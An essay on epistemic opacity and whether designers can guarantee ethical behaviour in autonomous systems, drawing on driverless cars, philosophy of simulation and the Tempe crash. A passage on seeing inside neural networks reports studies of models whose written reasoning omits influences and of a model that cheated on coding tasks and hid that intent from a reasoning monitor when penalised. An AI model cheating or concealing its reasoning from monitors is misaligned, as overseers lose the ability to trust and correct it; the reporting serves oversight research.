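# Epistemic opacity in autonomous systems and the problem of guaranteeing ethical behaviour

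## Autonomous systems and the argument that their behaviour cannot be guaranteed

An autonomous system is a machine that acts in the world without continuous human control. The usual example is the automated car, which carries passengers through traffic without a driver. Another is the language-model agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Such machines can injure people or treat them badly, and their designers would like to be able to guarantee that they won't. Mihály Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, argued that designers know too little in advance about what the finished machine will do to build ethical behaviour into its design. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, and a process is opaque, roughly, to someone who does not know everything that matters about how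 it works. Héder, of the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, draws his examples from cars but intends the argument to apply to autonomous systems in general.

### How an automated car works

Engineers have traditionally built driving systems as a chain of parts, each passing its result to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes these parts in order. A pedestrian waiting at a crossing can illustrate what each one does.

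When a pedestrian waits at a crossing, a driverless car's sensors register her first. On the driverless taxis run by the American company Waymo, laser scanners (lidar) measure the shape of the surroundings, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speeds through rain, fog or dust, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Localisation software compares the measurements with a stored map to work out the car's position and heading. Perception software sorts the sensor data into objects, including the pedestrian, and estimates the position and speed of each. Prediction software forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, including whether she will step out. Planning software computes a path for the car, perhaps one that slows before the crossing, and control software turns the path into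 commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The cycle then repeats, because the road may be slippery and the car has to measure what its last action achieved before it computes the next.

A mistake early in an autonomous system's processing can carry through to its behaviour. In 2018 a self-driving vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle in the street. LaCroix (2022) recounts in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the software apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and that it made no allowance for jaywalkers.

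For about two decades, driving software combined hand-written code with components trained on data. Individual modules might use machine learning, but engineers tuned them by hand and kept adding rules for rare situations, a list that Nebot and Berrio Perez regard as effectively endless. The connections between modules also caused problems. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well.

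Developers have since moved towards end-to-end driving, in which a learned system turns sensor data into a path or steering commands, and training adjusts all its stages together. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of handwritten rules with a single neural network. The term is now used loosely, and Guan and colleagues find that many systems called end-to-end keep structured intermediate steps, such as a grid of occupied space. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, calls it at best a great exaggeration to say, as many people believe, that Waymo still runs on handwritten rules while Tesla does not. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road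 users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo calls this layer a hard backstop, although it too is an AI system.

Training a self-driving car's system commonly has two stages. The system first learns to imitate human drivers by predicting, from recordings, what they did with the wheel and the pedals. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the system for outcomes they want, such as wider safety margins, and expose it to rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated. Engineers may set limits that the car must respect, but nobody specifies in advance the manoeuvre it will make when a particular pedestrian steps off the kerb. That manoeuvre depends on what the system has learned from the recordings and the rewards.

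### Design time and run time

Engineers call the period in which they design and build a system "design time" and the period in which it operates "run time". For a self-driving car, design time includes training, simulation and trials on closed courses, and run time is the drive itself. For a language-model agent, run time begins when somebody gives it a task. Héder emphasises the distinction because people know very different things in the two periods. At design time, the engineers have the code, the training data and the test results, but can only guess about the conditions on any particular street. At run time, the car is on an actual street with an actual pedestrian, but the engineers are not present.

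The two periods alternate over the life of a product. Waymo describes a cycle in which an automatic evaluator, the Critic, reviews the fleet's driving and flags poor performance. The company turns those events into new training material, tests the retrained software in simulation, and releases it only once its safety process has found no unreasonable risk. The simulated driving totals billions of miles, and Waymo (2026), introducing its latest simulator, claims that its software masters complex situations in simulation long before meeting them on public roads. Still, when the pedestrian steps out, the car is running whichever version its developers last released, and they cannot revise it in the second or two available. Héder grants that designers can imagine and even simulate some future situations, but these are only part of what could happen. Waymo's related reason for simulating so much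 is that driving on the road cannot reveal every edge case (a rare situation at the margin of what the system can handle).

### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the attempt to make machines whose own decisions are morally acceptable. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) made an early case for it in *Why Machine Ethics?*, opening with the example of driverless trains. They put aside whether a machine could be a genuine moral agent and asked how to get one to act as if it were. They also wrote that engineers often find they cannot predict how a system will act in a new situation, a difficulty Héder later built on. Hundreds of people may work on separate components, they noted, and perhaps none of them fully understands how the whole system will respond.

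The same three researchers had already sorted the available methods into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches in *Artificial morality* (2005). In a top-down approach, designers take principles that people already hold and code them into the machine. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes one such program, which contains a ranking of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". Other software identifies which principles each available action would breach, and the program selects the least unethical action according to the ranking.

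In a bottom-up approach, designers supply examples and the machine learns from them. In a program by Anderson and Anderson, also described by Charisi and colleagues, each example pairs a more ethical action with a less ethical one, and whole numbers record how far each action involves harm, benefit or respect for a person's autonomy. The program extracts a general rule from these pairs. Delphi, a later system, learned from far more material, 1.7 million human annotations according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026).

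*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, describes drawbacks both to coding moral principles into a machine and to having it learn them from examples. Coded principles make behaviour predictable, but people seldom state their moral knowledge in enough detail for concrete cases, so designers have to interpret it and may distort it. A machine that learns may learn the wrong rule, or fail to extend the right one to cases unlike its training data. Most automated cars are neither programmed with a moral theory nor trained on moral judgements. They are closer to what the philosopher James Moor called implicit ethical agents, machines such as aircraft autopilots, whose designers attend to safety without adding explicit ethics.

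Under either approach, researchers mostly settle ethical questions at design time. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that many of these questions cannot be settled in advance, because people's ethical preferences differ, conflict and change. For a drone that monitors the environment, for example, the acceptable level of disturbance to wildlife may depend on the season and on how nearby communities feel about it. They propose keeping legal and safety requirements fixed and having the system negotiate the rest with the people concerned while it operates. Héder raises a separate problem. Even if everybody agreed permanently about what the car ought to do at the crossing, the designers would still need to know what it will do.

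Engineers can seek a logical or a statistical guarantee about an autonomous car's behaviour. A logical guarantee is a proof that a model of the system never violates a stated property, given stated assumptions. If the real car differs from the model, or an assumption fails on the road, the proof no longer applies. A statistical guarantee is a bound, with a stated confidence, on how often the system fails under conditions like those of the tests. It allows some failures and does not identify the trips on which they will occur.

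### Héder's argument, step by step

The numbered steps below are a reconstruction of Héder's argument. He relies on the second premise without stating it explicitly.

1. With no human driver, the moral decisions that a driver would have made fall to the designers.
2. To guarantee ethical behaviour, the designers must know what the system will do in the situations it meets.
3. They cannot know this, because both the environment and the system itself are opaque to them.
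4. Trolley cases assume this knowledge, so designers cannot directly implement people's answers to them.
5. What designers cannot know on the drawing board they must learn by engaging with the built system.
6. Ethical design is therefore iterative, and some untested cases always remain.

A human driver is a moral agent who sees the situation and answers for what she does in it. In Héder's view, removing the driver means that every moral decision has to be made at design time, and responsibility seems to move to the designers. He uses the term "design-time knowledge gap" for the difference between what designers can know at that stage and what they would need to know to make those decisions. The gap arises from both the vehicle's surroundings and the machine itself. Most of his paper is about the machine, where he finds obstacles at every level, from the learned software down to the heat of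 the processor and the colour of the paint.

Much public discussion of automated cars has used trolley cases. In Philippa Foot's 1967 original, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The car version might replace the tracks with a group of pedestrians and a barrier. In both versions, the person answering knows what each choice will cause. Héder accepts that surveys built on such cases, of which the Moral Machine is the best known, reveal what the public prefers. But he objects that they treat the designer as a driver who sees exactly what is about to happen, when no designer is ever in that position. He proposes instead that people take part in tests of actual systems to find out which ones they feel able to predict. He expects this to take many rounds and variants, and expects that systems could still behave in unforeseen ways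 in untested cases.

Steps 2 and 3 alone imply that designers cannot guarantee ethical behaviour, and the two steps need different kinds of support. Step 2, that a guarantee requires knowledge of what the system will do, is a claim about what it means to guarantee something, so no road test could refute it. It can be read more or less strictly. Three years before Héder, Charisi and colleagues held the strict view that an algorithm for ethical decisions has to specify all possible scenarios and contexts. On a milder reading, it is enough to know that the system will stay within certain bounds, without knowing exactly what it will do within them.

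The claim that designers cannot have this knowledge (3) is mainly empirical. It is about what engineers can find out about real streets and real machines, and evidence can count for or against it. It is also partly conceptual, since Héder holds that many of the obstacles are inherent in designing an autonomous machine and so cannot be overcome.

The opening claim about the missing driver (1) is also mixed. An autonomous system lacks continuous human control by definition, but whether a given product is autonomous is a factual question. In the supervised driving systems that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, a person still watches the road and must be ready to take over, and in Tesla's first robotaxi trial remote operators could potentially intervene. Whether responsibility passes to the designers is a further moral question.

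Reading any trolley case (4) confirms that it stipulates its outcomes, but the claim that the answers are of no direct use to designers is inferred from the two claims about knowledge. The turn to engagement with the built system (5) adds the empirical assumption that people can learn from a working machine what they could not learn from its plans. Iteration (6) follows if each round of testing can reveal something that calls for a change. Some cases remain untested because any programme of tests is finite, while the situations on a public road have no fixed number.

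## What epistemic opacity is

The term "epistemic opacity" comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Scientists who use simulations depend on programs that perform far more calculations than anyone could follow, and philosophers disagree about what exactly a user of such a program doesn't know. The disagreement matters for Héder's argument because only some kinds of ignorance rule out a guarantee of ethical behaviour.

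### Humphreys's definitions

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, gave the standard definitions in 2009. A process is "epistemically opaque relative to a cognitive agent X at time t" if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque to X if and only if it is "impossible, given the nature of X ..." all of those elements. Greif's *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* calls this the earliest and most frequently cited definition of opacity in AI.

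Whether a process is opaque in this sense depends on who is examining it and when. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, imagine someone who knows how her computer's circuits work and writes a program in machine code that prints "hello world". She can justify every step the machine takes, so the process is not opaque to her, though it would be to most people. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, points out that a process that is opaque to an engineer today may be transparent to her once she has studied it.

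Essential opacity depends on what kind of knower X is, so study does not remove it. How many processes count as essentially opaque depends on what "impossible" means in the definition. If it meant logically impossible, hardly any would qualify, since a person checking a trillion steps involves no contradiction. Durán and Formanek take Humphreys to mean impossible for humans, who have finite time, space and mental capacity. On that reading, most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to us. Another philosopher, Julian Newman, blamed opacity on poor software engineering and argued that well-structured programs avoid it. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also hides things on purpose. A programmer can use a module without seeing its inner details, and she may then be unable to relate her program to what the hardware does.

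The phrase "epistemically relevant" has been harder to interpret. Humphreys had in mind a mathematical proof, whose reader attends to the steps that support the theorem and can skip the trivial ones. It is less clear which steps of a running program are relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, sees a dilemma here, which a driverless car illustrates. If the relevant elements are large stages such as perception and planning, an engineer can inspect the output of each of the few stages, so the car hardly seems opaque. If they are single multiplications, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

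### What the knower lacks

Durán and Formanek proposed that the relevant elements are the steps of a justification. A process is opaque to someone who does not have access to all of those steps and cannot survey them. They borrowed the idea of surveying from a debate about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours suffice for any map. Its proof used a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, too many for a person to work through in a reasonable time. As Beisbart acknowledges, this revision avoids the dilemma because nobody can check the whole computation by hand, however one divides it up.

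He doubts, however, that checking is all we want. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every calculation in a simulation and has confirmed that each is correct. She may still not see why the result came out as it did, or what would have happened if one step had gone differently. His real-world example is a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. To understand that figure, a scientist would need to know roughly how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what changes would have produced 0.32 metres instead. Usually the scientist can find out only by running the model again, which takes a great deal of computing time.

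Beisbart defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists, having set it up and applied it for the first time, would find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Opacity is thus a feature of the method, so a simple program is not opaque just because a particular scientist has never looked at it.

A designer may also understand one aspect of a system and not another. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things that a person might know:

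- the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs (functional transparency);
- how the code carries out that algorithm (structural transparency);
- what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data (run transparency).

Any of these can be present without the others. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and a physicist who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly could not tell from them that this had happened. With a neural network, engineers usually don't know the algorithm it follows. They know the procedure by which the network learned, and for a smaller network they could trace how thousands of artificial neurons respond to an image. But they may still be unable to say what rule it uses to recognise a pedestrian, or how much each neuron contributed.

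All these accounts attribute opacity at least partly to the limits of human knowers. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from those limits and would not change if they did. If he is right, training better engineers would not remove it. Uncontroversial examples of such opacity are hard to find. Humphreys once suggested that even the most complicated computation would become transparent if someone could slow it down and examine every step, which would make human speed the problem. Susan's case counts against that suggestion, since she has examined every step and still does not understand. But she might understand with a better mind, so her case doesn't establish Alvarado's stronger claim.

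San Pedro asks instead how far people can reduce opacity, and takes a simple pendulum as his test. Its motion obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where θ is the angle from the vertical, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the pendulum's length. Because of the sine term, San Pedro treats this as a problem for numerical simulation, which is opaque in the usual way. For small swings sin θ is very nearly θ, and the equation then has an exact solution that a student can follow:

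θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t), where θ₀ is the angle at which the swing starts.

An expert has made the process transparent by restricting the range of conditions, but San Pedro admits that this may only have moved the opacity into the expert's judgement about when the approximation is good enough. The designers of a driverless car make a similar trade when they confine it to mapped streets and fair weather, and they too need to know where the simplification stops working.

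### Héder's wider use of the word

Héder writes about the "design-time opacity" of a system's behaviour. In Humphreys's definition, this makes X the designer and t some moment before the system operates. It also stretches the definition, because Humphreys was concerned with a computational process and the elements that justify its result, while the factors Héder lists include human factors, the effects of having a physical body, and tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot fully put into words. Some of what he has in mind lies outside any computational process, such as whether a pedestrian will step off a kerb months after the system is designed.

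Héder uses "opacity" to cover both failing to understand the machine and being unable to predict what it will do. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

### Opacity and unpredictability

Imagine a sealed box that receives camera images and sends a signal to a car. Nobody understands its internal workings, but it outputs "stop" for every image. The box is opaque by every definition above, yet its behaviour is very easy to predict.

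Now imagine a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, in a workshop where engineers know the masses, the lengths and the laws of motion. This pendulum is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in how it starts grow roughly exponentially. An initial measurement error δ₀ becomes, after a time t,

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt),

until it is as large as the motion itself. The constant λ measures how fast the error grows. Suppose it grows tenfold every second. An error of a millionth of a radian then reaches a whole radian in six seconds, and the forecast is useless. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately buys only three more seconds. The engineers know everything about how the pendulum works and cannot say where it will be in a minute.

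One might reply that they don't know everything, because they lack the exact starting position. If that position is an epistemically relevant element, the pendulum is opaque after all. Beisbart's definition supports this reply, because it ties understanding to the ability to work out what a slightly different start would have led to. He counts simulations of the Game of Life as opaque for a similar reason. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, yet people find it very difficult to understand how its patterns arise. Creel also notes that the only way to predict the output of some computations is to complete them. A broad definition of opacity therefore includes much unpredictability, while a narrow one, under which a system is not opaque if its parts and laws are known, keeps the two separate. The narrow definition is more useful here, because opacity and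 unpredictability are handled differently in a guarantee.

If each rod of the double pendulum is a metre long, its tip can never be more than two metres from the pivot. A fence slightly further out will protect bystanders for as long as the rods and the pivot hold, even though nobody can predict how the pendulum will swing. The guarantee requires only a bound on the motion, which comes from knowing how the pendulum is built.

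The difficulty with the box is knowing that it will always output "stop". A thousand trials in a warm laboratory don't show what it will do on a freezing night. But suppose an engineer opens the box and finds that the output wire is soldered to a terminal that can carry only the stop signal. She can now guarantee the output as long as the solder holds, even though the rest of the box is still opaque to her.

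A guarantee therefore requires certainty that the system's behaviour will stay within the promised bounds, but not full understanding of the system or exact forecasts of what it will do. Opacity is an obstacle when the bounds can be established only by examining the part of the system that nobody understands. This favours the milder reading of Héder's second step, on which designers need to know only that a system will keep within limits.

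His problem remains, because ethical limits are rarely like the fence. A speed limiter can cap a car's speed without identifying anything on the road. But a car can follow the rule "Give way to people who are waiting to cross" only if it recognises who is waiting to cross, and it does this with a learned network. In such cases the designers need to know something about the opaque network itself, or find evidence that can substitute for that knowledge.

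### Seeing inside neural networks

A network can be opaque in how it operates or in what it has learned to represent, a distinction Greif takes from the philosopher Florian Boge. The second kind is easy to overlook when results are good. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) retells a well-known case in which a program meant to tell huskies from wolves relied on whether there was snow in the picture. A pedestrian detector that relied on the stripes of a crossing would have the same flaw, and might perform well until someone crossed elsewhere.

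Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned and how it uses that knowledge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of the internal steps by which one of Anthropic's language models produced its answers. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity representing Texas before it answered "Austin". Replacing that activity with the pattern for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the step was real. In Creel's terms, they had recovered a piece of the missing algorithm. However, they reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and explaining one answer does not establish limits on the model's other answers.

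Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. This would make them easier to supervise if the text reliably showed what led to the action, because a supervisor could read it and step in. But a model's account of its method can differ from the method it used. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model added two numbers by parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

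Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Although a mention of the hint was informative, the lack of one was very weak evidence that the model hadn't used it.

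A model's written reasoning can still expose misconduct. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), working at OpenAI, reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a second model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. They then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat during training. When the pressure was strong enough, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

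This kind of visibility does not necessarily improve as models do. An assurance that depends on reading a model's reasoning may weaken when the developer replaces the model, so someone has to recheck it each time.

### Trust without transparency

Durán's computational reliabilism starts from the fact that people trust many instruments they could not explain. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. Durán and Formanek applied this view to simulations. They argued that scientists may be justified in believing a result even if they cannot follow the computation behind it. The grounds they gave for such belief include tests of the program against known solutions and real data, checks on its robustness, the track record of similar methods, and expert knowledge.

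In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to algorithms more widely, including machine learning. An algorithm is reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time, and people judge its reliability by indicators outside the algorithm. He compares it to a microscope, whose users rely on the laws of optics behind its construction, their own prior knowledge, and a scientific community that can accept or reject what they report seeing. He groups the indicators for algorithms into technical performance, the soundness of the scientific concepts built into the program, and scrutiny by the communities concerned through debate, testing and replication.

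High accuracy alone does not justify believing a system's output. Durán's example is a neural network that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy. Its developers could show which facial features it used, such as the shape of the mouth, but they had no explanation of how those features were connected with crime. In his view, they therefore had no justification for believing that any particular face belonged to a criminal.

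A manoeuvre is neither true nor false, so reliabilism applies to a car only through the belief that its manoeuvres will be acceptable. In principle, designers can be justified in holding that belief even if they don't understand the machine, a possibility that Héder's argument leaves out. But reliabilism only requires the process behind a belief to be right most of the time, which is a weak standard when one failure can kill someone.

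Humphreys raised a version of this worry in a 2020 lecture, arguing that a single grave error can destroy our grounds for relying on an algorithm even if it barely alters the success rate. Durán takes the challenge seriously and discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4, but the value for Ariane 5's horizontal velocity was too large for the space the software allotted to it.

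His defence is to set conditions on when trust should survive an error. If the same grave error recurs when someone reruns the algorithm in similar circumstances, it is probably systematic and not bad luck. If a better indicator of reliability becomes available and undermines the old one, users must revise their judgement. And if conditions change, an indicator remains good evidence only if the methods behind it are also reliable in the new conditions. When people began wearing surgical masks, for instance, users of face-recognition software had reason to suspend their trust until someone adapted the software or people stopped wearing masks.

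This last condition is sensible, but it exposes the main weakness of reliabilism as an answer to Héder. Indicators are scarcest when a new system enters new conditions, which is when designers most want a guarantee. The system has no record yet, the experts' experience comes from other machines, and the test data come from other streets. Software updates partly recreate this problem. Durán leaves open whether indicators are available, says that his account gives no absolute assurances, and accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was considered a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

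A reliabilist can answer that few systems are wholly new. A self-driving car entering its second city already has tested brakes and a perception system with a track record, and engineers can examine which parts of that record still apply. This is a fair reply for parts whose working conditions the engineers can specify. But the Ariane engineers also had a component with a good track record, and they did not know that one of its working conditions no longer held.

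Durán relies on the wider community to notice indicators that have been overlooked. His example is NarxCare, a program that wrongly flagged a patient as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Cross-checking her medical history would have revealed the mistake. But somebody has to suspect an output before they check it, and an autonomous car may cause harm before anyone can check its output.

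## Why designers cannot foresee what the system will do

Héder's design-time knowledge gap comes from both the machine and its environment. The designers of a driverless car know only some of the situations it will meet and only some of the ways it will respond, so they cannot fully foresee what it will do.

### Inside the machine

Engineers build a car in layers, called its technological stack. The driving program runs on an operating system, which runs on a processor, which sits in a vehicle with brakes and sensors. Different teams make different layers, and each team can mostly ignore how the layers below its own work. Héder describes how the layers are related using the idea of dual control, which he takes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A lower layer limits what can happen in the layer above it without determining what does happen. For example, a processor limits how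 many instructions the driving program can run in a second, but does not determine whether the program gives way to cyclists.

Héder's example is a DNA computer that Stojanovic and Stefanovic built in 2003 to play tic-tac-toe. They represented each of the nine squares chemically. A human player moves by adding the right molecules, and the reactions that follow produce the machine's reply. The machine plays a perfect strategy, although no line of code contains it. If the chemicals deteriorate, the machine may still reply, perhaps with a bad move, and nothing in the game itself shows whether the reply is faulty. The experimenter can notice the problem only because she is outside the game and can inspect the chemicals.

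Héder then imagines this computer on board a vehicle. Its strategy might steer the vehicle somewhere acidic, and the acid would change the reactions on which the strategy depends. A real driving program can also take its own hardware into conditions that damage it. The program can check its own files, and engineers can add redundant data to correct errors, but the checks run on hardware that may itself be failing. So a proof about the program covers the car only while the layers beneath the program work. Engineers have only statistical knowledge of those layers, such as how many years an average memory chip lasts before some of its bits fail.

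This argument succeeds against anyone who claims certainty, but it is weaker against an engineer who only wants silent failures to be rare, since a car can carry temperature sensors and a second computer that monitors the first. She must still estimate how often both computers will fail together, and she cannot deduce that from the design.

A car's colour can also affect its safety. Héder imagines a manufacturer that tests a bright yellow automated car and then produces an otherwise identical one in pale grey. The grey car has more accidents where there are many pedestrians, who see it less easily. Nothing in the source code, the software settings or the vehicle's blueprints distinguishes the two cars. A manufacturer that suspected the paint could test its effect in a trial, but the difficulty is in thinking to suspect it. A finished car has many properties that its design leaves open, and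 nobody can work out from the design alone which of them affect safety.

Heat affects the car in a less visible way. A processor warms up as it calculates, and it slows down to avoid overheating. On a hot day, the same computation takes longer, or the car completes less of it in the time available. A real-time operating system can ensure that certain operations finish within a fixed time, but engineers also let the car calculate more when it can, because extra computation may help it identify an object better or locate itself more precisely. The car may therefore register the same pedestrian in the same place differently on a cool morning and a hot afternoon. Engineers could treat a test at the guaranteed minimum of computation as a lower bound on performance only if they showed that extra computation never makes performance worse, and they have no general reason to expect this of a learned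 network.

Even a car in perfect order has only statistical knowledge of what its actions will achieve. The distance it needs to stop is approximately

d = v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, μ measures the grip between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 45 mph, about 20 metres per second, a car with μ = 0.9 stops in some 23 metres. With half the grip it needs 46. The car cannot measure μ exactly beforehand. Its feedback cycle corrects many errors as it brakes, but cannot recover road that the car has already used up. The car is also uncertain about what lies ahead of it. Héder points out that a realistic description of a dangerous moment would attach probabilities both to the outcomes of each manoeuvre and to the objects involved, and that the probabilities themselves come from past data.

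### On the road

Designers overlook some situations and consider only milder versions of others. During a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars, unable to handle the lack of traffic lights, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* Any designer would think of a single failed traffic light, but it is harder to foresee what happens when lights fail across a city and many cars with the same software respond at once.

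Learned software also depends on where its training examples came from. Tesla trains on footage from its customers' cars, so Héder expects the examples to over-represent the habits of people who can afford a Tesla and the roads of countries where many people own one. On other roads, the probabilities the car relies on could be badly wrong. Crashes are also rare, as LaCroix notes, so a system that needs many examples has few of the events that matter most.

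People also react to the machine. Suppose a car is heading for a pedestrian and has room to swerve left or right. She has time to jump, and may jump to the side the car has chosen. At best, designers have a probability for each of her moves, and even that may change as people get used to driverless cars and learn what they can get away with in front of them. In *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, a presentation for Australia's defence science agency, Reid takes the general point that interaction makes outcomes unpredictable from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Reid adds that more data improves knowledge only if the process that produces the data stays the same and long samples settle to a representative average. Traffic that adapts to driverless cars may not meet the first condition.

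Some people will try to deceive the system. Researchers have fooled neural networks with stickers on road signs, image noise that humans cannot see, and a picture projected onto a wall. An attacker can also overwhelm a system with input, or create a situation in which they can predict what it will do. If everyone knows that a car always stops for a person in the road, anyone can hold it up by standing there. Designers want users to be able to predict what the car will do, but this also helps attackers.

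### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own experimental driving system and was testing it on an 11.2-mile loop, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. Herzberg's death is unusually well documented because the car recorded how its software classified her as she crossed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used these records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

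| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
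| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

LaCroix, relying on an earlier report, includes "person" among these labels, but according to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

The sensors had thus detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, and the failure lay in how the software then used the detection. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and the goal that the designers had assigned to that class of object. A vehicle in a lane, for instance, would normally continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects and assumed that they would stay where they were. Whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded the past positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg's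 past positions led across the road, but the software kept changing her label and discarding them.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use only such a person's observed movement to predict that she would cross, and only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

When the software finally recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for a full second. Uber had included this delay because the experimental system raised false alarms, and the company wanted to avoid needless violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert her. Uber had also capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², although the SUV could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road. At 43 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s²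 needs roughly 27 metres to stop, and Herzberg was about 22 metres ahead. The designers had decided that if maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the car should sound an alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

All of this relied on the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up again only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two operators to one.

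Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which favours its product, but an independent test on a closed course also found that the standard car would avoid a dummy or slow down considerably.

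The Tempe crash only partly supports Héder's argument. His gap concerns what designers cannot know, and Uber's designers could have foreseen much of what went wrong. Nobody at Uber could have predicted that sequence of labels that night, but the NTSB held that the company should have anticipated people crossing between junctions. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing there, and it trained operators to deal with jaywalkers. Uber knew about the danger but had not designed the software to handle it.

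His argument is stronger when applied to how the rules combined. Delaying the brakes for a second is defensible if the operator is watching, and ignoring an object's past positions when its label changes is defensible if labels are stable. Each rule depended on something else working, and on the night of the crash several of those things failed together. Uber afterwards made the software keep past positions when a label changed, and removed the braking delay. It then ran a later version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. In the simulation, the software recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew what had gone wrong, so the result shows that the fault could be repaired, but not that Uber would have found it without the crash.

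### School buses and a flooded road

Recent robotaxi cases raise the same question about what designers could have foreseen. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The rule is explicit and every designer knows it. Yet in October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

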